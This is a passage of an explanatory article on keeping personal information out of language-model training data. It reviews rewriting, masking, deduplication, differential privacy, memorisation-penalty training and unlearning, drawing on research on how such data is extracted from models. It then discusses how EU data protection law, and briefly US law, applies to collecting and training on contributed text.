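The test may overstate the improvement from plain paraphrasing. It prompted the student model with the original wording, which was not in the model's training data, although the drug name often still was. Someone who prompted the model in the style of the paraphrases might recover more names. The test also used drug names, so it doesn't show how often a patient's name would leak.

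Even a good rewriter struggles with repetition, because it treats each copy separately. If it leaves a detail in place 2% of the time, the chance that the detail survives in at least one of 64 copies is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

After GPT-5.5 replaced the details, a model trained on the rewritten records gave nearly all the planted names probabilities as low as those from a model that had never seen the records. The exceptions were individual names that GPT-5.5 had missed, which is another reason to check the output. A language model can help. When Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues had GPT-5.6 score the rewritten records for privacy, its scores closely tracked the leakage they later measured (a rank correlation of 0.89).

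Rewriting can damage the content too. In one record, GPT-5.5 changed a heart bypass into a different procedure. That is harmless in a made-up patient history, but in instruction data the answer may depend on the procedure. If the physiotherapist's question is about exercises after a knee replacement, the rewriter mustn't change the operation.

### Guarantees for synthetic text

Differential privacy can limit how much any one record influences the synthetic text, and so how much a reader can learn about that record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes three approaches. A project can fine-tune the generator with differential privacy, which gives the best text if there is enough private data and computing power. It can apply differential privacy while an ordinary model writes, as Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025) do in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language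 Models*. Or it can have a model write candidates without seeing the private data, and use the private records only to choose among them.

Ma and Rajtmajer add random noise when they choose among several summaries of a seed, but the guarantee this provides covers only that choice. A model wrote the summaries from the seed itself, so if every summary mentions the ferry captain, choosing one at random doesn't protect her. Ma and Rajtmajer's 0.5% to 1.2% figure comes from a run without the noise, so it reflects the filters and the rewriting.

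Projects also have to decide what counts as one record, which *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* (2024) describes as a significant obstacle for text. If Nowicka appears in three of the five pairs, a privacy guarantee that applies to each pair separately protects her less than it seems to.

Differential privacy is a poor fit for a set of five seeds because it hides each record's influence among many others, while a seed is meant to influence the output strongly. But with so few seeds, a person can simply check them by hand. InstructLab limits the pairs in a file to about 2,300 words, which takes roughly ten minutes to read. Replacing Nowicka with an invented patient during this check keeps her out of everything the teacher model generates from the file.

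## Does removing personal information reduce what the model remembers?

A model can't memorise a detail that appears nowhere in its training data, though it may still guess that detail. Scanners miss some details, and a model can memorise those. Experiments with email addresses suggest that adding or removing one person's details can change whose details a model reveals. Several training methods reduce the remaining risk, but they often make the model less useful.

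### What removal can achieve

A fine-tuned model's training data includes the pre-training data, which the people who fine-tune it usually can't change. If the base model memorised Marta Nowicka's phone number from an old web page, deleting the number from a volunteer dataset doesn't remove it from the base model.

Removing personal information also doesn't prevent a model from guessing it. In Furukawa and Oprea's medical test, about half of the email addresses recovered could be recovered without fine-tuning, so removing the addresses beforehand should only roughly halve the success rate.

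Masking also misses revealing details outside a scanner's categories, such as the invented drug names in the medical records used by Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues. They also warn that checking for word-for-word repetition is an incomplete test. A model that rarely repeats a record verbatim may still reveal its content when answering an ordinary question.

### Fine-tuning on masked data

Furukawa and Oprea also used Presidio to mask their medical and legal conversations, then fine-tuned a model on the result. This is how Presidio did on the medical data, counting a detail as masked even if it got the wrong label:

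| Type of detail | Share masked | Share of masked items that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 99% | 99% |
| Names | 100% | 69% |
| Web addresses | 100% | 63% |
| Dates | 100% | 13% |
| Locations | 62% | 56% |

A model trained on this text could memorise at most a few of the email addresses, but more than a third of the locations, including some street addresses and postcodes. How many it memorised is unknown because Furukawa and Oprea report no extraction attack on this model. Their figures for the legal and medical data match in all but one entry, which is surprising for two different collections, so it is safer to treat them as one result than as two that agree.

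Masking barely affected general measures of quality. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal data. Masking did much more damage in tasks that need personal details, such as editing a patient's email to a doctor or listing nearby clinics. The model trained on unmasked text never wrote a placeholder in these replies, but the one trained on masked text did so in 35.7% of the medical replies and 15.2% of the legal ones, even though the prompt supplied the details it needed.

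Some placeholders also had the wrong type. The model replaced the names and addresses of clinics with labels for people or dates, as Presidio had often done in the training data. Presidio had also mislabeled medication quantities as dates. Surrogates would eliminate the placeholders but not these errors, because software that mislabels a dose as a date would replace it with an invented date.

### Does masking stop extraction?

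An older study did attack models trained on masked text. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, on court cases, company emails and reviews of health services. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with masking, with differential privacy (a training method that limits the influence of each record), and with both. These are the results for GPT-2 Large on the court cases:

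| Test | No defence | Differential privacy | Masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training details found in about 4 million generated tokens | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing detail correctly restored to a sentence | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing detail correctly chosen from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Detecting whether a sentence was in the training data (0.5 is guessing) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
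| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

The tests excluded details that the base model could already produce, so they counted only what fine-tuning added. After masking, the success rate fell to 1%, the rate expected from random guessing among 100 candidates.

The zeros are partly a result of the method, because the same software masked the training text and decided what counted as personal information in the tests. If it missed a surname, the surname stayed in the training text, and the tests didn't count it when the model produced it. Lukas and colleagues cite recall of 84% to 93% for software trained on labelled examples of the same kind and 77% for software without them. They conclude that masking can't fully prevent leakage.

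Masking also left the rest of each sentence intact, so an attacker could still often detect whether a sentence had been in the training data. Masking harmed the model less than the rise in perplexity suggests. The undefended model's perplexity also rose from 9 to 14 when the researchers masked the personal details it generated, so much of its advantage seems to have come from predicting the details that masking is meant to remove.

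### When one address helps to reveal another

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied whether one person's details affect what a model reveals about others. They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia articles, using each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the articles. They had checked that the base model didn't already produce the addresses in response to their prompts.

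The test for leaks used 25,000 prompts, each a random ten-token piece of web text, and the model generated 256 tokens from each. An address counted as extracted if it appeared in both the output and the training data. The prompts contained no information about the address's owner, so this test was harder than giving a model someone's name and asking for the address.

Borkar and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training and tested each one. Some addresses became extractable soon after the model trained on them. Others became extractable only later, although the model hadn't seen them again. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they found. The models also regularly stopped producing addresses they had produced before, and some of these addresses returned after further training on similar text.

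Suppose a model trains on the address marta.nowicka@example.com and doesn't reveal it. If the model then trains on messages that mention other people called Marta or Nowicka, it becomes more likely to generate the pieces of her address, and someone may then be able to extract the whole address.

To test this explanation, the researchers collected 177 cases of assisted memorisation from five training runs. They went back to the previous saved copy of the model, removed from the next batch of training data any text that overlapped with the names in these addresses, and repeated that part of the training. Afterwards, they could extract only 10 of the 177 addresses.

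Adding addresses had a larger effect. The team built ten datasets, containing from a tenth of the addresses to all of them, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on each. When the models sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the one trained on half the addresses revealed 57 and the one trained on all of them revealed 283. If each address had carried the same risk in both models, the second would have revealed about 114.

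The earlier addresses had also become easier to extract. The full model revealed over seven times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. The increase was smaller when the models always chose the most likely token.

Borkar and colleagues then removed every address that their prompts had extracted, fine-tuned the base model again and repeated the test. The same prompts extracted addresses from the new model that they hadn't extracted from the old one. The team removed these too and continued until the fourth update, when the prompts extracted nothing more. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in image classifiers and named it the onion effect, because removing one layer exposes another.

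### How much of this is chance?

Two training runs rarely produce identical models, so some addresses would appear and disappear even if nobody changed the data. Borkar and colleagues checked for this effect in several ways, and the evidence is stronger for some of their findings than for others.

One experiment on assisted memorisation used four addresses that the model had revealed only after training on later text. It replaced that later text with fresh text in seven trials per address, and the address became extractable in 35.7% of trials on average. Later extraction therefore depended partly on the text that followed the address and was not just a delayed result of the original training, but more than one set of texts could lead to it.

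If a random change of text is enough to prevent nearly two-thirds of later extractions, much of the drop from 177 extractable addresses to 10 could have happened without removing the overlapping names. The overlap still seems to matter, because only 6% of the addresses remained extractable after those names were removed, compared with 36% after a random change. But the 36% is based on only four addresses, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

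Another analysis supports the role of overlap. Among addresses with the same first name, a simple statistical model identified with 94% precision and 87% recall which ones later became extractable. It relied mostly on how many pairs of adjacent tokens each address shared with recent training text.

To test the effect of adding addresses, the team compared how many of each smaller dataset's addresses were revealed by the models trained on more data. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the earlier ones. The team calculates odds of less than one in 100 million that this is due to chance. That overstates the certainty, because the 45 comparisons involve only ten models and so aren't independent, but the trend is clear. Part of the explanation may be that a model trained on text with more addresses probably writes addresses more often, which gives every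 address more chances to appear.

The evidence for the onion effect has the weakest control. The team trained five more models without removing anything, and all five revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal. But these five models appear to have had the same data in the same order as the original, so they differed only because of tiny variations in the hardware's calculations. Removing addresses also shifts all the later text relative to the block boundaries, because the team had joined the text together and cut it into blocks of 128 tokens. A better comparison would replace the addresses with harmless words of the same length. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, which suggests that almost any change to the data can alter which addresses a model reveals.

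The original model had already given the newly exposed addresses probabilities close to those of the addresses it did reveal, so a small change was enough to expose them.

All of these experiments used email addresses, which often contain names that occur elsewhere in the data. Phone numbers and birth dates have less in common with ordinary text, so later training may be less likely to help reveal them. The models are also small and old by current standards. Borkar and colleagues also found assisted memorisation in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, and confirmed the effect of adding addresses in Gemma 2B, but both models date from 2024.

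### Partial cleaning and deletion requests

Partial cleaning should protect most people directly and lower the average risk for the rest. In the experiment with growing datasets, addresses in the smallest dataset were the hardest to extract, and a scanner that missed a random tenth of the addresses would leave a dataset much like that one. Because removing some addresses can expose others, a few people may still become easier to expose than they were before.

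If a scanner masks email addresses but leaves names in signatures and greetings, those names can help a model reproduce any address the scanner missed. This is a reason to mask both, even when the main goal is to protect contact details.

How a project chooses what to remove also matters. Borkar and colleagues removed only the email addresses that their prompts had extracted, and each round left others near the threshold for extraction. If they had removed every email address in the data, none would have been left to expose. Testing a model for leaks can show that screening has failed, but deleting only what the test finds is a poor substitute for screening.

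Deletion requests cause a similar problem because they remove details one person at a time. Suppose Nowicka asks a project to delete her conversation, and the developer removes it and fine-tunes the base model again. The new model can't have memorised her address from that dataset, provided no copy remains, but it might now reveal the address of someone who made no request. The developer should therefore repeat the leak test for everyone in the data, not only for her. Handling requests in batches would leave fewer new models to test.

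The risk to a contributor can also change when no one has requested a removal. If a project's dataset doubles after someone donates a conversation, a model trained on the larger dataset may be more likely to reveal that person's address. A leak test on the earlier model can't rule this out.

### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated records is simple and protects people in every model trained on the dataset. Lukas and colleagues found that leakage rose roughly in proportion to repetition. By that rule, reducing 50 copies of a letter to one would cut the expected leakage of its details by 98%, and reducing two copies to one would cut it by half.

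Deduplication is less certain to help when there are few copies, since Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent effect below ten. It also can't make a single remaining copy safe. In Borkar and colleagues' study, each address occurred only once, and the models still output hundreds of them.

Most deduplication software looks for identical or nearly identical records. It would merge two copies of the same letter but leave a patient's phone number in three different letters about her. To find such repeats, a project has to compare personal details rather than whole records. It can use a scanner's output to count how often each name or number occurs and have someone review the most frequent ones.

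### Differential privacy

Other defences work during training, so they protect only models trained with them. A project that publishes its data can't make other developers use these defences.

Differential privacy limits how much a training method's output can depend on any one record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, M a training method that involves some randomness, and O any set of possible trained models. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O,

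P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small extra allowance. Lukas and colleagues used an ε of 8 in their experiments and set δ to one divided by the number of records. If a model trained without Nowicka's record had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing her phone number, training with the record could raise that chance to at most about 0.3% plus δ, since e⁸ is about 2,981. If the chance without her record was already 1%, the limit would be above 100% and guarantee nothing.

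Differentially private training calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The size limit keeps any single record from moving the weights far, and the noise hides the small effect the record still has.

Differential privacy protected details much better in practice than it guarantees. It reduced the share of details extracted from the court cases from 23% to 3%, and the protected models never revealed a detail that occurred only once. On the company emails, they revealed no real phone numbers but some email addresses, which tend to resemble their owners' names.

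How much differential privacy reduces a model's performance depends partly on the size of the dataset. Lukas and colleagues found that a set of 1,268 court cases with hand-labelled personal details was too small to give both reasonable privacy and a useful model. Szep and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B and found that differential privacy preserved about 92% of ordinary fine-tuning's improvement in task score on 26,306 discharge summaries, but only 46% on 2,553 pathology reports. The two tasks used different scores, so dataset size may not be the only reason for the gap. Many volunteer datasets are closer in size to the set of pathology reports.

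### Penalising memorisation directly

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that differential privacy gave up most of the benefit of fine-tuning on student essays and clinical cases. They propose a method called TRAP, which builds their split-data test for memorisation into the training itself. A model trained on one half of the data serves as a reference while the main model trains on the other half. If the main model's advantage on a token exceeds a threshold τ, the software adds a penalty to the loss:

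loss = −log P_main + w × max(0, log P_main − log P_reference − τ)

Here w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the usual training signal for any token above the threshold, so training on that token no longer pushes its probability up.

The method doesn't need anyone to mark the personal details, so it could also protect any that a scanner missed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report that, in tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, it brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. But it requires training a reference model, and in its basic form the main model learns from only half the data, which may be a serious loss for a small volunteer dataset.

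Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a simpler method called Goldfish, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss. If the loss skips one digit of a phone number, training doesn't directly teach the model that digit, which makes the full number harder to reproduce. Unlike differential privacy, neither method gives a mathematical guarantee.

### One person in many records

Differential privacy usually limits the influence of one record, but a person can appear in many. If ten records contain Nowicka's phone number, a model can learn it from all ten together, even though each has little influence by itself.

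The definition shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. Removing her completely means removing k records, and each removal can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε. Together they can change it by up to e^(kε). For ε = 1, leaving out δ, and with a one-in-a-million chance of revealing her number without any of the records, the limits are:

| Records that contain her number | Maximum factor | Maximum chance of revealing it |
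|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | About 3 in a million |
| 5 | 148 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | 22,026 | About 1 in 45 |

These are upper limits, and the actual risk could be much lower. But a project that promises its contributors "ε = 1" would give Nowicka a far weaker guarantee than people would expect from that number.

Lukas and colleagues distinguish protecting the people who supplied the data from protecting the people it is about. Suppose five coworkers each contribute a message that mentions a sixth coworker's cancer diagnosis. Differential privacy can hide whether any one of them contributed, but the model can still learn the diagnosis.

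A developer can treat all of one contributor's records as a single unit. This protects a donor who has shared hundreds of messages, but it doesn't help the sixth colleague, whose diagnosis is in five people's contributions. Protecting her would require grouping the records by everyone they mention, which means finding every reference to her, including "my manager" and misspelt versions of her name. That is at least as hard as masking them. A limit strict enough for the largest possible group would avoid this work, but Lukas and colleagues warn that it would badly damage the model. Szep and colleagues couldn't test protection per patient because their hospital data didn't show which letters belonged to the same person.

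TRAP has a similar weakness. If Nowicka's number occurs in both halves of the data, the reference model learns it too, so the main model has little advantage over it to penalize. Splitting the data by contributor would help with a contributor's own details, but not with details that appear in several contributors' data.

### Unlearning and preference training

A developer can also try to correct a model after fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues tested two such methods on the discharge summaries and compared them with differential privacy. One, an unlearning method called UnDial, trains the model to give lower probabilities to chosen names. The other, preference training, trained the model to prefer passages with the personal details masked over the originals, using 5,636 pairs.

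The table gives the number of correct name completions when the prompt included the name's first letter. The figures for fine-tuned 1B models are averages over several training runs, and the 8B figures come from single runs:

| Method | Correct names, 1B model | Task score, 1B model | Correct names, 8B model | Task score, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 0.52 | 83 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 0.72 | 48 | 0.74 |
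| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 0.70 | 50 | 0.72 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 | 0.70 | 51 | 0.64 |
| Preference training | 31.0 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.70 |

For the 1B model, differential privacy reduced correct completions by 40%, the most of any method. Much of this apparent reduction comes from one unusual run with 91 completions, which raised the average for ordinary fine-tuning. The number of different names stayed at 13 to 14 for every method. Fine-tuning had added little memorisation in this test, so the defences had little to remove.

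On a broader measure that counts any name from the dataset, not just the correct one, differential privacy reduced the number of different names the model produced by 64% in one run, from 4,453 to 1,589. But the base model produced 3,974 by guessing, so the drop can't consist only of memorised names. Szep and colleagues noticed that the protected model sometimes repeated itself, which could explain part of the drop. When they instead sampled 32 answers to each prompt, the protected model produced more correct names than the ordinary one (1,109 against 849).

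They also describe training with differential privacy as unstable because it often needed larger batches, bigger training steps and more time, and its results varied. Yet in their repeated runs, its correct completions varied much less than those of ordinary fine-tuning. This may be because good settings are hard to find but give fairly consistent results afterwards. A volunteer project would still need the resources to find those settings.

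Correct completions fell most strikingly after preference training on the 8B model, from 48 to 3. The training probably suppressed the names rather than erasing them. The base model had produced 83 correct completions without having seen the letters, so preference training must also have suppressed names that the model could guess. It had trained the model to write placeholders where names would go, and the test then checked whether the model wrote names there. The names could still be recoverable in other ways. Furukawa and Oprea cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who partly reversed this kind of training in commercial models and recovered training data.

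Szep and colleagues trained the model to forget 6,000 names, then measured leakage on different ones. Their test shows whether unlearning some names makes a model less likely to reveal others. It doesn't settle whether unlearning can satisfy a deletion request, because someone who asks for deletion wants to know whether the model still reveals their own name.

Combining defences didn't reliably help. A model given preference training after differential privacy scored lower on the task than with either method alone, and it lost most of preference training's advantage when the researchers sampled many answers. Using the unlearning method during fine-tuning instead of afterwards backfired, raising correct completions from 91 to 6,841, although these included only 142 different names. A developer who adds a defence therefore needs to test the finished model for leaks, because a method designed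 to suppress names can make the model repeat them.

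## What does data protection law ask of those who collect and train?

In the EU, anyone who collects contributions or trains a model on them needs a legal justification for using each person's information, and must leave out any personal information their purpose doesn't require. A contributor can't supply that justification for other people whose information appears in the contribution. These duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation and the Court of Justice's rulings on its meaning are binding, and national regulators enforce the GDPR with orders and fines. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), publishes guidelines and opinions that show how regulators are likely to read the law, but a court can disagree with them.

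### One email, two people

Suppose a volunteer called Dana submits this request to an instruction dataset:

> Shorten this for the team: "Dana, I'll miss Thursday's handover because I have a kidney scan that morning. If anything urgent comes up, call me on 020 7946 0517. Viktor Hale"

The glossary in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. In Dana's request, that includes the scan and the absence on Thursday as well as Viktor's name and number. Even if the name and number are masked, a colleague could still recognise Viktor if Dana's username shows where she works, and the rest of the email would then still be personal data.

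Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to use the data. The project is a controller because it chose to collect and publish contributions. A company that downloads the dataset to fine-tune a model makes its own decisions about how to use the data, so it is also a controller and can't rely only on the project's promises.

Dana may also be responsible. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but in 2003 the Court of Justice read an almost identical earlier exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, who taught catechism in a Swedish parish, had published web pages about her colleagues and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. The court held that publishing this on the internet, where anyone could read it, was not a household activity, and that the reference to the injury was health data. A contributor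 who submits a colleague's email to a public repository, as InstructLab's contributors could have done, is in much the same position.

### Why Dana's consent doesn't cover Viktor

The GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data. Consent is one, but it has to come from the person the data is about. When Dana ticks a project's consent box, she can agree to the use of her own username and writing, but she can't agree on Viktor's behalf, however the box is worded.

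The project therefore needs another basis for Viktor's details, and the usual candidate is "legitimate interests". It has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The controller or someone else has a legitimate interest. Training a useful writing assistant could qualify.
2. The use of the personal data is necessary for that interest. Viktor's real phone number isn't, because an invented one would teach the model just as much about shortening emails.
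3. The person's interests and rights don't outweigh the controller's interest. Viktor wrote to one colleague and had no reason to expect publication.

The number fails at the second step, before any interests are weighed. The scan is even harder to justify, because the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a separate exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, concerns people in Viktor's position. It reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages they would obtain through AI agents connected to users' accounts. The companies have now committed not to. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion on "users and non-users" and a breach of the GDPR, and points out that the people who wrote to the user probably don't know about the agent.

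That case involves access on a far larger scale than one pasted email, and the statement is a regulator's position, not a court ruling. But the objection that people don't know what is happening also applies to Viktor, since it makes little difference to him whether Dana or a piece of software copied his message.

The law also requires the project to tell people what it does with their data. The Irish regulator has told companies that openness afterwards cannot make up for failing to inform people beforehand (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). The project can easily inform Dana on its submission form. For people whose data comes from someone else, the GDPR makes an exception if informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The project's only way to reach Viktor may be the phone number it shouldn't have, so removing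 his details is simpler than informing him, and better for him.

### Data minimisation

Under the GDPR's data minimisation rule, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The rule is binding but general, and doesn't specify a scanner or a minimum recall. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on 7 July, are the most detailed recent guidance on applying it to training data. They cover private organisations that scrape text from outside sources, or reuse a dataset someone else scraped, to train or fine-tune generative models.

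A company that fine-tunes a model on chats scraped from public share links is therefore directly covered, but a project whose volunteers type in their own examples isn't. The guidelines point out that the situations they leave out can still be subject to data protection law. Most of their suggestions on minimisation have an obvious counterpart for contributed text:

| Suggestion for scraping | Possible counterpart for contributions |
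|---|---|
| Define precise collection criteria | Ask for tasks that don't need real documents |
| Filter out certain categories before collection | Scan the text in the contributor's browser |
| Exclude websites that typically contain certain data | Refuse pasted emails and medical letters |
| Apply syntax-based filters after collection | Run patterns and checksums on the server |
| Replace some or all real data with synthetic data | Insert surrogates, or write new examples |
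| Anonymise or pseudonymise what remains | Mask the text and keep usernames in a private record |

Syntax-based filters alone would miss Viktor's name and the scan.

The reasoning behind the table also applies to contributed data because it is based on general articles of the GDPR, which apply however the data is collected. Some arguments in favour of scraping don't apply, though. Under the guidelines, collecting only freely accessible data is a safeguard that can help justify scraping, but Viktor's email was never public. A project that publishes it may therefore have a weaker case than a company that scrapes a blog.

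For sensitive data, the EDPB accepts that an earlier court ruling about search engines may help a scraper that picks up some health data incidentally, provided the scraper takes measures to prevent its collection and spread. The law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) interprets this as requiring demonstrable safeguards before, during and after training. By contrast, a project that invites people to paste in real work emails would struggle to argue that it collected the health details in them incidentally.

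These guidelines are not final. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and in mid-November its consultation page still offered only version 1.

The *DPC AI Insights Report*, a September report from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, covers the regulator's dealings with companies over about 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025. The regulator's views carry unusual weight because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The report's summary lists data minimisation among the areas where the regulator secured "significant improvements", along with legal basis, transparency and the protection of children. The report names legitimate interests and transparency as the regulator's main concerns.

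The report describes voluntary discussions that mostly ended in recommendations, so it shows what the regulator asks for but doesn't set rules. Following the recommendations doesn't guarantee approval. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* notes that Meta and LinkedIn had to add minimisation measures before training on EU users' data, yet the regulator had not found either company's training compliant.

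*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2503310269*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, reasonably argues against removing too much. It says that models need some information about people to learn how language refers to them, and that masking or filtering it can make their output worse. The placeholders in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment support the second point. But the argument is strongest for public figures and historical events, and it gives no reason to keep a private person's phone number.

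### When does a trained model count as anonymous?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong interest in showing that their models contain no personal data. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB when a model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. TechRepublic explains that the developer has to consider whether someone could trace training data back to a person, directly or through prompts. Under the opinion, the likelihood of each must be insignificant, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

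Extraction tests are the natural way to check a claim that a fine-tuned model is anonymous, though a successful extraction is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a tester gives the model Viktor's name and it produces his number, which the base model can't do, that is strong evidence against the claim.

The opinion sets no numerical limit for "insignificant". Suppose a developer tests 1,000 randomly chosen people from the training data and recovers nobody's details. The developer can then be about 95% confident that the same test would recover details for fewer than 0.3% of the people in the data. If the data covers 50,000 people, up to 150 could still be exposed, and a regulator would have to decide whether that number is insignificant.

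The tests also have to match how the model is released. A developer who publishes the weights can't rely on a test that used only chat replies, because anyone with the weights can read the token probabilities and fine-tune the model further. The tests should also cover attacks that detect whether a record was in the training data. These attacks often still worked after masking in Lukas and colleagues' experiments.

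The opinion is not legislation, but national regulators can't easily ignore it, because the Board can issue a binding decision if one of them departs from it. Mondaq's *All I want for Christmas is an EDPB opinion* points out that the Board answered only the Irish regulator's questions and left out several other GDPR principles. The omissions include the special rules for sensitive data, which matter a great deal for a message about a kidney scan.

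One of those questions was what happens to a model after unlawful training. Under the opinion, if the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, although the developer can still be liable for the training. If it isn't anonymous, other companies that use it can also be affected. *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, reports that the EDPB has warned companies using someone else's model that they may face enforcement if they fail to assess whether its developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. A fine-tuning project should therefore keep records of where its contributions came from and how it screened them.

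### Deletion after publication and after training

Viktor can ask the project to erase his data if, for example, the project had no legal basis for using it or no longer needs it. There are exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair. If the project relies on legitimate interests, he can also object on grounds relating to his own situation, and the project must then stop using his data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The project normally has one month to respond to either request. Dana can withdraw her consent at any time, but this doesn't make the project's earlier use of her data unlawful.

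Besides deleting the record from the project's own server, a controller that has made the data public must take reasonable steps, considering the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants copies erased. It must also notify the recipients to whom it disclosed the data of the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

A project that requires people to request access has a list of whom to contact, while one that allows anonymous downloads might only be able to post a notice on the dataset's page and release a corrected version. The law therefore gives projects a reason to record who downloads their data, in addition to controlling access.

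After training, the duty depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, Viktor keeps his rights even though the data is now spread across billions of weights. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the legal blog Privacy World, reports that the EDPB's draft guidelines acknowledge that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something, but objects that the requirements aren't always adjusted accordingly.

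That is a fair criticism of guidance that expects a perfect technical remedy, but it also strengthens the case for screening before training, because a developer who knows that deletion will be difficult can't easily argue that it was reasonable to skip a check that takes little effort. Opinion 28/2024 also allows regulators to order a developer to erase the dataset or the model itself where that is proportionate. A filter that blocks Viktor's number in the model's replies is a milder remedy, but it leaves the number in the weights.

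### Will the EU change the definition of personal data?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the package would add three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the amended definition, information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person it relates to, even if someone else could.

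If a project replaces contributors' names with codes but keeps the list linking codes to names, the data is pseudonymised and remains personal for the project. Under the Commission's proposal, a developer who downloads the coded version and can't identify anyone in it could treat it as non-personal and train on it without needing a legal basis.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the new definition. Its position, announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current one. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position also adds rules on pseudonymisation. These rules could bring back part of the Commission's idea. A September draft, described by Tar (2026) in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, left the general definition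 unchanged but stated that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

The law has not changed yet. Parliament and the Council must both approve the package. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February. Negotiations between the two can begin only after that.

Supporters of the Commission's version argue that the current definition of personal data covers too much. The Commission presented its version as a reflection of recent case law. Its draft text, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), cites the court's view that identification isn't reasonably likely if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that regulators have turned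 the GDPR into a "law of everything". The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* calls the Council's retreat a step in the wrong direction.

On the other side, White quotes the EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In a paper summarised in Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, argues that it would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU. He also warns that attempts to revive the change continue.

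For contributed text, the argument depends on what a recipient can really do to identify people. Lermen and colleagues spent a few dollars per attempt on identifying forum users, which is hard to describe as disproportionate effort. A dataset's terms may forbid de-anonymisation, as ShareChat's do, but a contract isn't the same as a legal prohibition. So even under the Commission's test, a developer with a capable model and web access might not be able to claim that free-text conversations are non-personal.

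The Council's position also includes an article on training AI under legitimate interests, which could matter more to developers than the definition. The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) claims that the article would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, and that its references to existing rights add nothing because those rights would apply anyway. White's milder account describes clarifications of the legal basis and a need for safeguards. The article's effect will depend on the final wording and on whether courts still examine necessity. If they do, using Viktor's phone number would be no easier to justify than it is today.

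### The United States

The United States regulates privacy mostly through state and sector-specific laws, so the rules depend on who holds the data. California's Consumer Privacy Act applies mainly to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, which leaves out most volunteer projects. Its general deletion right covers information that a business collected from the person requesting deletion. Viktor's details came from Dana, so he might not have that right, though the GDPR would give him one.

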